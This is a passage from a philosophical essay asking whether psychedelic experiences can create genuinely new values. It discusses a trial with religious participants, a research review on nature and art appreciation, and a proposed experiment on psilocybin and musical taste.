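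Even a large and perfectly blinded version of this trial would not have shown people gaining a new final end, because the participants had already devoted their lives to religion. The writer Michael Pollan reports that the researchers wanted to know whether the experience would renew their faith. A tired minister may be like the young Mill, who had kept his beliefs but lost the feelings that went with them. Restoring those feelings would be remarkable, but the minister would be recovering an old end. Ranking a session as deeply significant shows even less, since a person can value the experience and still live as before.

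*Psychedelic unselfing*, a review of research on how psychedelics change values, describes changes that look more like new ends. In one experiment, people still felt more closely related to nature 12 months after taking a psychedelic, and an online survey found a similar change after two years. Pooled data from eight double-blind studies of healthy volunteers also suggest that people come to appreciate art and music more, as Jane wants to, though the review gives no figure for how long this lasted in those studies. Much of the other evidence comes from surveys of people who chose to take the drugs and may already have been more drawn to nature and art.

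Suppose that Jane took psilocybin while a symphony was playing and loved symphonies from then on. The drug might have helped her hear what is good about them, or it might have attached a powerful feeling to whatever was playing, as Mill thought pleasure becomes attached to money. Researchers could test this by adapting the design that Meskin and colleagues used for paintings. They would play good music to some participants on psilocybin and bad music to others, and ask months later what each group had come to love. If both groups loved whatever they had heard, the drug would be a poor way to learn which music is good, even if the participants' love was sincere.
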